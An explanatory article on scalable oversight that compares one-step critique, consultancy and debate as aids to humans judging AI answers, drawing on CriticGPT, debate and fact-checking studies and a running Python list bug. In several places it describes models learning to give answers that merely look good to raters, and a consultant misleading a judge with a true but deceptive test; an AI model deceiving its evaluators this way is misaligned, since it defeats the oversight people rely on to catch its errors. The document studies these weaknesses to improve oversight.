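# One-step critique, consultancy and debate as aids to humans judging AI answers

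## What are critique, consultancy and debate?

Critique, consultancy and debate are procedures in which AI models help someone judge an AI model's answer. In a critique, a model points out flaws in the answer once. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In a debate, two models argue opposing positions before the judge, usually over several rounds. All three are forms of scalable oversight, which seeks methods that let people, or weaker models, judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. The judge gives the final verdict, and in experiments is sometimes a person and often a smaller model standing in for one.

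Judges need such help because of how developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This rewards whatever the raters approve, including flaws they miss. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model may learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones at all, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a critic model to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT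 training data that people had rated "flawless".

Ordinary users have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a situation much like consultancy.

### Judging unaided, and with a critique

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of n separate lists, and a model returns this:

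```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The function is wrong because `[[]] * n` makes one empty list and repeats it n times, so anything the user later adds to the first list also appears in all the others. McAleese and colleagues use this bug to illustrate how their contractors planted errors in working code. The original line, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, correctly makes a new list each time. A casual check would miss the bug because both versions print `[[], [], []]` when n is 3.

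An unaided judge sees the request and the function, then accepts or rejects the function. An experienced Python programmer may spot the fault at once, but someone who runs the function and sees three empty lists will accept it.

"Unaided" can refer to two baselines in the literature. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge model answers the question itself, choosing between two options without help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also includes a version in which the judge sees the problem and a finished answer and only labels that answer right or wrong. Checking can be easier than solving, so a procedure may beat one baseline but not the other.

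Critique adds a single message, in which a critic who has seen the question and the answer explains in plain language what is wrong with the answer. In the format of McAleese and colleagues, each comment is attached to a quoted piece of the answer. In their sample critique of the function, the critic quotes `[[]] * n` and writes, "This creates multiple references to the same list." The critic then explains that an edit to any element will change them all. The judge can then test this by adding an item to the first list and looking at the second, and reject the function. The model that wrote the function cannot respond, and the judge cannot ask the critic follow-up questions.

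Critics also report flaws that do not exist. A critic might claim that the function crashes when n is zero, though it correctly returns an empty list. A judge who believed this would reject the function for a bad reason, and would also reject the correct version. Much depends on whether the critic may decline to object. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even of a perfect answer, and used a separate score to indicate whether a critique was worth requesting.

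### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for evaluating debate. The judge sees two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, but a consultant, either a model or a human expert, argues for only one of them. The judge may question the consultant between speeches before deciding.

In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses which answer the consultant defends, and half the time it is the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a single expert is deliberately dishonest in half the sessions and the judge cannot check the expert's claims. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists it among the set-ups that can induce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation.

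In a consultancy session, a judge sees the two versions of the function, and the consultant is assigned to argue for the faulty one. The consultant first points out that a call for three lists prints three empty lists. When the judge asks whether the lists are separate, the consultant says yes and suggests replacing the first entry with a new list containing the letter x, which will change only that entry. The test works as described, and Python prints `[['x'], [], []]`. But the replacement only makes the first entry refer to a new list. The other two entries still refer to the same list, so if the user adds an item to one, it appears in both. The judge has asked the right question and received a true but misleading statement, and nobody in the session has any reason to mention the test that would expose the fault.

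In open consultancy, a term from Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend. A consultant that knew about shared lists would choose the correct version and give the judge a sound explanation of why each list is new. A consultant that had written `[[]] * n` by mistake would defend it, and the conversation could go just as it did above, including the replacement test, without any intent to mislead.

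Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend mainly changes how often the judge has to resist an argument for a wrong answer. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, consultants who could choose defended the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, compared with 50% by design when the answer was assigned. Elasky and colleagues prefer the open version, in which the consultant chooses, as a baseline for this reason.

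*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases together, written by models that never saw each other's arguments. For the function, the judge would read one case for `[[]] * n`, with the replacement test, and one for the correct version, with a demonstration that adding x to the first list made by `[[]] * n` makes x appear in every list. The judge now knows that something is wrong but has to work out alone why two accurate tests seem to conflict.

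Arnesen and colleagues also tried an "ensembled" form of consultancy, in which the judge scores each consultant's case in a separate session and the researchers average the results. This corrects for a judge who trusts every consultant too much, but the judge cannot compare the arguments.

### Debate

Debate came earlier, as a proposal for training. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The original rules allow both agents to state the same answer, but most later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one.

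In a debate about the function, the debater assigned to defend `[[]] * n` opens with a printout of three empty lists. The opponent opens by adding x to the first list and showing that x appears in all three. In the next round, the defender presents the replacement test and claims that the lists are separate. This misled the judge in the consultancy, but here the opponent can respond. The opponent explains that replacement swaps one entry without changing the shared list, and that a check in Python will show that the entries in the original output are all the same object. The judge now has an explanation that accounts for both tests, and rejects the function.

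The turn rule determines whether the opponent can give that answer in time. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument from the same round, so the opponent can answer the replacement test immediately. In a simultaneous debate, both sides see only the transcript of earlier rounds, so the opponent must wait until round three. If the debate has only two rounds, the misleading test goes unanswered. The drawback of sequential turns is that one side always gets the last word.

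Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous turns for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because earlier work had found judges leaning towards the second speaker. Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential turns and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by sequential turns.

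When sides are assigned, one debater must argue for a wrong answer, even though the model may well know it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied "open debate", where one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must take the opposite side. Elasky and colleagues went further with proposer-critic debate, in which a proposer writes and defends an answer and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Neither may switch position once the debate has begun, and both can win or lose. Given the faulty function, a competent critic would disagree and add x to the first list. Given the correct one, it would agree, and both would argue the same side to the judge. The judge labels one answer right or wrong instead of choosing between two.

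Critique can be called a one-step debate because it is a proposer-critic debate cut short after the critic's opening, with only an answer, an objection and a verdict. Elasky and colleagues run this shortened form as "openings-only" debate. Step counts vary between papers. Saunders and colleagues also count the answer as a step, so their "2-step debate" has no rebuttal. The hope for longer debates is that they let someone show the judge when a claimed flaw is itself flawed, a possibility Irving and colleagues point out. McAleese and colleagues built their system around a single critique, and they list as one of its limitations that it may be substantially weaker than consultancy or debate.

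"Debate" also refers to a method that has little to do with oversight, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and take a majority vote. The aim is a better answer from the group. If every model wrongly treats `[[]] * n` as making separate lists, the vote will be unanimous and wrong, with no outside judge to be persuaded otherwise. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of discussion did no better on reasoning tasks than a plain vote over the same number of answers. Judged debate can also involve a vote, but among the judges. Carro and colleagues replaced the single judge with panels of three to seven, which voted or deliberated after reading a debate.

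### Opposition, replies and evidence

At least two differences could explain why a judge does better with debate than with ordinary consultancy. In debate, the judge hears an opposing side, and the two sides reply to each other. In the running example, the judge learned about the test of adding x to a list from the opposing side, and learned why the replacement test was misleading from the replies.

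Double consultancy gives the judge an opposing argument but no replies, so Arnesen and colleagues treat the difference between debate and double consultancy as a measure of how much refutation matters. Elasky and colleagues measure the same effect by deleting the rebuttals from a debate and seeing whether the judge does worse.

Access to evidence is another explanation. In a hidden-evidence setting, the models can read material that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues, for example, asked questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the full text, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verbatim quotations, which the interface highlighted as authentic. A debater in this setting can help the judge just by quoting the right sentence, even if it argues poorly.

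Extra rounds also give the judge more to read. Each round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, and debaters who went on indefinitely could have disclosed all of it. A longer debate may therefore help mainly because the judge has read more, rather than because the debaters reply to each other. Michael and colleagues partly controlled for this by giving the lone consultant twice as much space for argument and quotation as each debater.

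In a visible-evidence setting, the judge sees everything the models see but is less able to check it. The function is an example, since it is two lines long and the judge can run it. Quoting the faulty line to the judge adds no information, so any help has to come from an explanation or a well-chosen test. If the judge could see the printout but not the code, quoting that line might be enough for anyone who knew Python to decide the case.

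Kenton and colleagues ran both sorts of task: reading comprehension with an article hidden from the judge, and mathematics, coding and logic with nothing withheld. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no private source text, and had a strong model argue before weaker models or lay people. The two sorts of task still overlap somewhat in that study, because a lay judge of claims about supersonic aircraft, for example, lacks facts that the model learned in training.

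### Scoring the judge

All the experiments compare the judge's verdicts with known right answers, but they score those verdicts in different ways. In the following invented example, three judges each assess the same 100 answers, 40 wrong and 60 right.

| Invented judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 40) | Right answers rejected (of 60) | Accuracy | Errors caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
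| Trusting | 16 | 6 | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Suspicious | 30 | 20 | 70% | 75% | 0.70 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The trusting judge rejects 16 wrong answers and accepts 54 right ones, so 70 of 100 verdicts are correct. The share of errors caught is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, which is 16 of 40, or 40%. The other 24 are cases of over-endorsement, where the judge accepts a wrong answer.

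Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of answers the judge placed in a class that belong there with the share of answers belonging there that the judge found. It equals twice the number of correct placements, divided by the sum of the number the judge placed in the class and the number truly in it. The trusting judge accepted 78 answers, 54 of them correctly, and there are 60 right answers in all, so F1 for right answers is 108/138, or 0.78. F1 for wrong answers is 32/62, or 0.52, which makes macro-F1 about 0.65.

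A judge who accepts every answer catches no wrong ones but still scores 60% for accuracy, only ten points below the trusting judge. This judge's macro-F1 is just 0.375, because the F1 for wrong answers is zero and lowers the average. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because the share of wrong answers varies between their tasks and because consultancy in particular inclines judges to agree with the proposer. The problem is milder when the judge chooses between one right and one wrong answer, as in the experiments of Michael and colleagues. Accuracy is adequate there because a judge who believes every assigned consultant scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

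The trusting and suspicious judges are equally accurate, but the suspicious one catches nearly twice as many errors and wrongly rejects 20 good answers. Which is better depends on the purpose. Elasky and colleagues argue that over-endorsement does more harm in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a wrongly rejected answer only goes unrewarded. A programmer who has to investigate 20 complaints about working code may prefer the trusting judge.

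## How many errors does a single critique help people find?

In the first large test of critique, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to list the flaws in a summary, a simpler task than giving a verdict. Those who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. Everyone could read the original text, so this was a visible-evidence setting. Nobody replied to the critiques, so the gain came from seeing objections, not from an exchange between opponents.

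### Summaries

Each task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, the question was about a story's setting, and the answer was a medieval kingdom ruled by a good and active king. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the king is Steve, from Minecraft).

Saunders and colleagues trained the critic to imitate human writing. Labellers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to write similar ones. The labellers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model on the labellers' summaries and critiques, repeating this cycle over many rounds. Labellers also marked whether each summary had a flaw and whether each critique was valid and helpful, and the model learned from these labels to score summaries and critiques. The same model wrote the summaries, critiqued them and scored both, so the critic was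 no more capable than the writer.

The researchers used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Six labellers worked on each question, two per summary, and one of each pair had help. Those with help saw up to eight critiques together, with the ones that the model scored as most helpful at the top. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

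Assisted labellers took most of the flaws they listed from the model and edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws they found were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones.

Labellers might list more flaws with assistance only because they accept whatever a model suggests. The misleading summaries made it possible to check this, because their authors had written down the flaw they planted. Unassisted labellers found that flaw 27% of the time, and assisted labellers 45%. The authors also judged whether the other listed flaws were genuine, and found that 73% were without assistance and 71% with it. But the assisted lists were longer, so they also contained more invalid complaints. The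 reported averages imply roughly 0.39 invalid complaints per misleading summary with assistance and 0.23 without.

The choice of task probably favoured the critic. Saunders and colleagues first asked labellers to compare answers, which proved harder to work with, and chose flaw-finding partly because they expected it to show the effect of assistance most easily. On the other hand, the summaries left little room for help. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

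### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues suspected that their models could often tell that an answer was bad without producing a critique that explained why. To test this, they compared three abilities by asking how good an answer each one would yield:

- **Generation:** take a single answer from the model.
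- **Discrimination:** take two answers and keep the one that the model scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** take two answers, have the model criticise both, let a person judge how serious each critique is, and keep the answer with the less serious one.

One measure was how often people prefer the resulting answer to a single sample from the model. A random choice between the two answers would win 50% of these comparisons, and a perfect choice would win 75%. If answers chosen by discrimination win more often than answers chosen by critique, the model's score must contain information that its written critiques leave out.

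On the summaries, discrimination won more often than critique, and its lead did not appear to shrink in larger models. The same gap appeared on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. OpenAI concluded from the summary results that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

"Know" may be too strong a word because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might predict a flaw without having located one, by recognising the style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. In a later experiment, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore a poor guide to everything a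 critic could find, and McAleese and colleagues left the size of the gap as an open question.

Either way, a judge may see no serious critique of a flawed answer, even when the flaw would have shown up in the model's own score.

### Code

McAleese and colleagues studied critique on harder material, using Python answers from ChatGPT's training data. They tested their critic, CriticGPT, on two sets of bugs. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier reviewer had noticed. Contractors added the planted bugs, like the faulty list function, to working code. The natural set is more realistic but also easier, since a person had already caught every bug in it. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

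CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, through RLHF, instead of by imitation. A contractor planted a bug in some code, described it, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractor knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded expert. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

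For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques unaided. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per task, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 62.8% of cases, and on planted bugs in more than 80%. (The 63% in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) is a different comparison, between CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which happened to come out almost the same.)

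Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques also caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the human reviews were short, and secondarily because the contractors had gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. They add that better human reviewers surely exist. The count of planted bugs is the more reliable of the two results, because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall but agreed much more about whether a critique had identified a specified bug.

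Neither result involves a person using a critique. To test this, the researchers gave contractors a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors often deleted comments and rarely added their own. Their reviews were more comprehensive than unaided reviews, and other contractors preferred them in 60.4% of cases. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, theirs were no more comprehensive but contained fewer false objections, though still more than unaided reviews did. So the contractors seem to have helped mostly by removing some of CriticGPT's bad comments, and to have found little that it had missed.

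Critiques also helped people find errors outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem.

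### More catches, more false objections

One of CriticGPT's published critiques identified a real security flaw but also exaggerated other problems. A user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. The answer checked whether the file's path began with the text `/safedir`, so a file in a neighbouring folder called `/safedir_old` would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this flaw. It also flagged that the function opens files only for reading, and warned of "unintended vulnerabilities". The user had not asked for write access, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates the severity of the issues other than the security flaw.

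Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a false objection. Models that invented more problems also caught more real ones.

To control the balance, the researchers added a search when CriticGPT wrote its critique. The search makes the model begin each comment by quoting a piece of the answer. It samples four ways to continue, keeps the two with the highest predicted ratings, and repeats this for four rounds, which produces 28 candidate critiques. It then selects the candidate with the highest value of

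predicted rating + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a number the researchers set. A higher λ favours longer critiques that cover more ground, and a lower one favours short critiques with fewer spurious claims. Their four settings gave an average of two to five quoted passages.

Nobody knows which setting is best for training. Finding out would mean collecting a separate set of human ratings at each setting and training a model on each set, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a false objection.

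Later systems face the same trade-off. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) describes an industrial tool that filters out nitpicks and invented problems. Its designers track both the share of key bugs it includes and its rate of false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Developers can ignore valid suggestions, so the low figure does not prove that the rest were wrong, but it does mean that people read many comments for each one they use.

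In computer security, reading bug reports has become a burden. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty program, which rewarded people for reporting bugs, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The same paper describes how more than 80 AI agents, some explicitly told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. A single test on the software refuted the claim. Adding more critics, even adversarial ones, does not necessarily remove a false objection if they all find it plausible.

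### Finding flaws and reaching the right verdict

A reviewer who lists more flaws may still make the wrong decision. Saunders and colleagues counted flaws, and the main results of McAleese and colleagues concern the quality of critiques. Neither study included a debate, so neither can show whether further steps would have done better. (Later work with model judges finds that the opening critique accounts for most of debate's benefit.)

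McAleese and colleagues did measure verdicts in one side experiment, reported in an appendix. They paired solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to choose the working one without running any code. Showing the contractors critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy, even though it fell as the problems got harder, which left room for improvement.

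The researchers suspect that an imbalance of effort explains the result. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would fool a person, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution, and it failed to spot the bugs. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result does not rule out that a better critic would help. Still, in the CriticGPT project's only direct test of the judge's question, critique made no clear difference.

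Scoring verdicts for accuracy also has a weakness, because a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a judge rejects the faulty list function because of a crash that doesn't happen, the verdict counts as correct even though the judge missed the real bug.

Researchers can detect such cases only if they know where the error is. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had checked the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. The researchers asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. The table gives the best score by any model they tested and a human expert baseline. The first question is scored by F1 for correct solutions and the second by the share of flaws correctly identified,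 so the two columns are not on the same scale.

| Material | Is it flawed? Best model / expert | What is the flaw? Best model / expert |
|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | not scored | 40% / 26% |

Some models were good at recognising that a solution was flawed but poor at identifying the flaw. On graduate-level science problems, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying what was wrong with them. As a critic, GPT-4o would more often have correctly warned a judge about an error but explained it badly.

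The bottom row shows the hardest case for a judge, where the argument reaches the right verdict about the code but gives faulty reasons. Even the best model found the fault less than half the time. Experts also disagreed a good deal about these arguments, so the task may be hard partly because the right description of the fault is ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues also used another model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

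They did not test people with and without critiques. With their annotations, an experiment could score judges on both the verdict and the reason, and so distinguish a critique that reveals an error from one that only makes the judge suspicious.

### Assisted reviewers since CriticGPT

Both OpenAI studies used models that have long been surpassed, so their catch rates are now mainly of historical interest. Their findings about people may have lasted better. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) report a controlled experiment with 29 developers and 72 code reviews. They planted 48 problems, ranging from logic bugs to misleading documentation, in 12 small programs. They asked each developer to review three different programs: one from scratch, one starting from a GPT-4 review, and one starting from a review that identified every planted problem. The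 researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they worked from scratch or started from a GPT-4 review. The GPT-4 reviews already identified 42% of the problems on average, so the developers added very little. They kept most of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged, while developers working from scratch covered a wider range of lines. The assisted reviews contained more issues in total, but the additional ones were of low severity. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review were no faster and no more confident than those who worked from scratch.

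When developers started from the complete review, they usually reported all of the problems, so people are evidently willing to act on a good critique. The GPT-4 reviews fell short because they missed more than half of the problems and drew attention away from the rest of the code. However, the experiment is small, and the 95% interval for the effect of the GPT-4 reviews runs from half to double the odds of finding a given problem.

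Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the human reviewer has finished. Seeing it first may narrow the reviewer's attention, but developers may prefer that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish firm WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

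Newer critics should miss fewer errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through recent models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false objections, and no human judge took part, so we can't tell how many bad comments an editor would have to read to find the good ones.

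Scientists who have read AI reviews report both benefits and drawbacks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected assessments by 45 scientists of AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist said an AI comment raised a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. Another thought the AI reviews were very good on technical matters but found points in the human reviews that "can only come from years of experience". *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where survey respondents valued the thoroughness of the AI reviews but complained of nitpicking and factual misreadings.

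These are opinions about critiques, and there is very little evidence on how critiques change a reviewer's decision. In a small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique might have narrowed the spread by anchoring the four readers' judgment, but four ratings of one paper are too few to establish that.

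In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce the judge's task in mathematics by requiring a critic to back its claim with specific evidence, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, that someone can check without understanding the whole solution. Adding an item to the first list and seeing it appear in the others would be such evidence. A panel of models rules on the claim, and people decide only when the panel disagrees. If the evidence holds up, the answer is wrong, but an answer that no critic has refuted so far may still be wrong. The method limits the harm from false objections as long as the evidence is checked correctly, but Marro and colleagues use it to rank models and do not test whether it improves human verdicts.

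The best recent data on verdicts come from a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether individual sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. Participants could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant that had broken the sentence into claims, looked for evidence, and reached a verdict. The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right for 80.6%. People were more accurate than the assistant only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, by 71.3% to 60.5%.

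The researchers tested ten forms of assistance on those 280 sentences. When people saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the assistant was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI judged the cases it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people had no assistance.

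The assistant could support a sentence as well as object to it, so it was not strictly a critic. But a critique resembles the less successful forms of help, because it comes with the conclusion that the answer is wrong. The results suggest that a critic should give the judge evidence to check, and that its opinion of the answer may do more harm than good. As the participants gained practice, however, even evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed a conclusion made them less accurate.

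## Why might further steps find errors that one critique misses?

A critique can be wrong, and if nobody is allowed to answer it, the judge has to notice the error alone. Suppose a model returns the correct function from the running example, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and a critic objects that Python creates the empty list once and reuses it, so that all n lists are the same list. The objection is false here, but it would be true of `[[]] * n`, which is a common bug, and a printout of three empty lists would not disprove it. A judge who half remembers that bug may well reject a good answer.

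If the model that wrote the function can reply once, it can propose a test that makes three lists, adds 7 to the first, and prints all three. If the critic is right, Python will print `[[7], [7], [7]]`. The judge runs the test, sees `[[7], [], []]`, and can reject the objection without knowing how Python builds lists.

The reply helped because it gave the judge the right test. If the critic had claimed that the function crashes when n is zero, the judge could have called it with zero without needing a reply. Replies help only with objections that the judge cannot check alone. That may be one reason why removing the rebuttals made almost no difference to the judge's macro-F1 in the code and logic experiments of *When does debate help a weak judge?*.

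### How a reply changes the test an answer must pass

Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is". Let J(a, c) mean that the judge still accepts answer a after checking critique c. With a single critique, an answer stands if no possible critique sinks it:

∀c J(a, c)

If the answer's author may reply, the answer stands if every critique has a good enough reply r:

∀c ∃r J(a, c, r)

If the critic may then reply with a further message d, the condition becomes ∀c ∃r ∀d J(a, c, r, d). Each extra turn adds a quantifier, and the quantifiers alternate between ∀ and ∃ because the two sides want opposite verdicts.

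Under the one-critique rule, the judge believes the false objection and rejects the correct function. Allowing a reply can prevent that mistake, but it can also lead the judge to accept a wrong answer. If the debate about `[[]] * n` had stopped at the replacement test, the judge might have accepted the faulty function, because the opponent needed one more turn to explain the trick. So no fixed number of turns suits every question. The exchange has to continue until it reaches a statement that the judge can check correctly.

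The order of the quantifiers also shows what replies add to opposition alone. Saunders and colleagues showed labellers up to eight critiques at once, which widens the search for a damaging objection. But each extra critique only adds another "for every", and several in a row are equivalent to one, so there is still no chance to answer a false objection. In double consultancy, neither side sees the other's case, so the defence has to satisfy ∃r ∀c J(a, c, r), meaning that a single text must cope with every possible objection. A right answer is easier to defend when its defender reads the objection first.

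### From a few turns to PSPACE

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, ranks problems by the same alternation of quantifiers. A polynomial-time procedure stands in for the judge. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems that such a procedure can solve alone make up the class P. Adding one "there is" gives NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. Each further alternation leads to the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. A mate-in-two chess puzzle has the form of the third level, because White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a move that gives checkmate.

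In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues place AI training methods on this ladder. Training a model to imitate human answers stays at P, because a person must be able to solve the problem to demonstrate the solution. RLHF reaches NP, because the person only has to evaluate an answer. Adding a critique reaches the second level, where the person only has to recognise a valid critique. At the third level, another model would criticise the critiques, and people would judge those criticisms.

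Saunders and colleagues also simulated the second level on their summaries. They called a summary good if its best critique was not helpful, using a model's helpfulness score in place of the human judge. Sampling more critiques made this rule better at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, as one would expect from a better search over "for every c". But the rule never did as well as asking the model to predict whether a summary had a flaw, and its improvement seemed to be levelling off. They suspect that the helpfulness score rewarded nitpicks. If so, J was the wrong check, because a critique can be valid and helpful without showing that the answer is bad.

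If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, debate can settle problems up to PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge. The proof is only a couple of lines long, because a textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating chain of quantifiers with an easy check at the end. The debaters fill in the chain, and the judge does the check. Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ, or even that P differs from NP, though most complexity theorists believe that they do.

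Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes there are below 2^1,000, which is far too many to list. She states a total, along with the number of primes in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after about 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge needs only some addition and subtraction and a quick test of whether that number is prime, and Alice cannot lose if she tells the truth from the start.

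The same idea is meant to work for everyday questions. In another example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete case for Bali would cover every point and counterpoint, including how the beaches compare and whether Hawaii would be better, but the judge hears only one line of argument. That line is evidence about the others because each debater would have taken a better one if it existed. The example also shows the danger of stopping early, since a judge who felt sure after Alice's passport objection would have chosen Alaska.

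### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

The theorem requires both debaters to play optimally and the judge to make no mistake on the final check. To extend the idea to people and language models, Irving and colleagues add what they call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present the complexity results only as analogies, and treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

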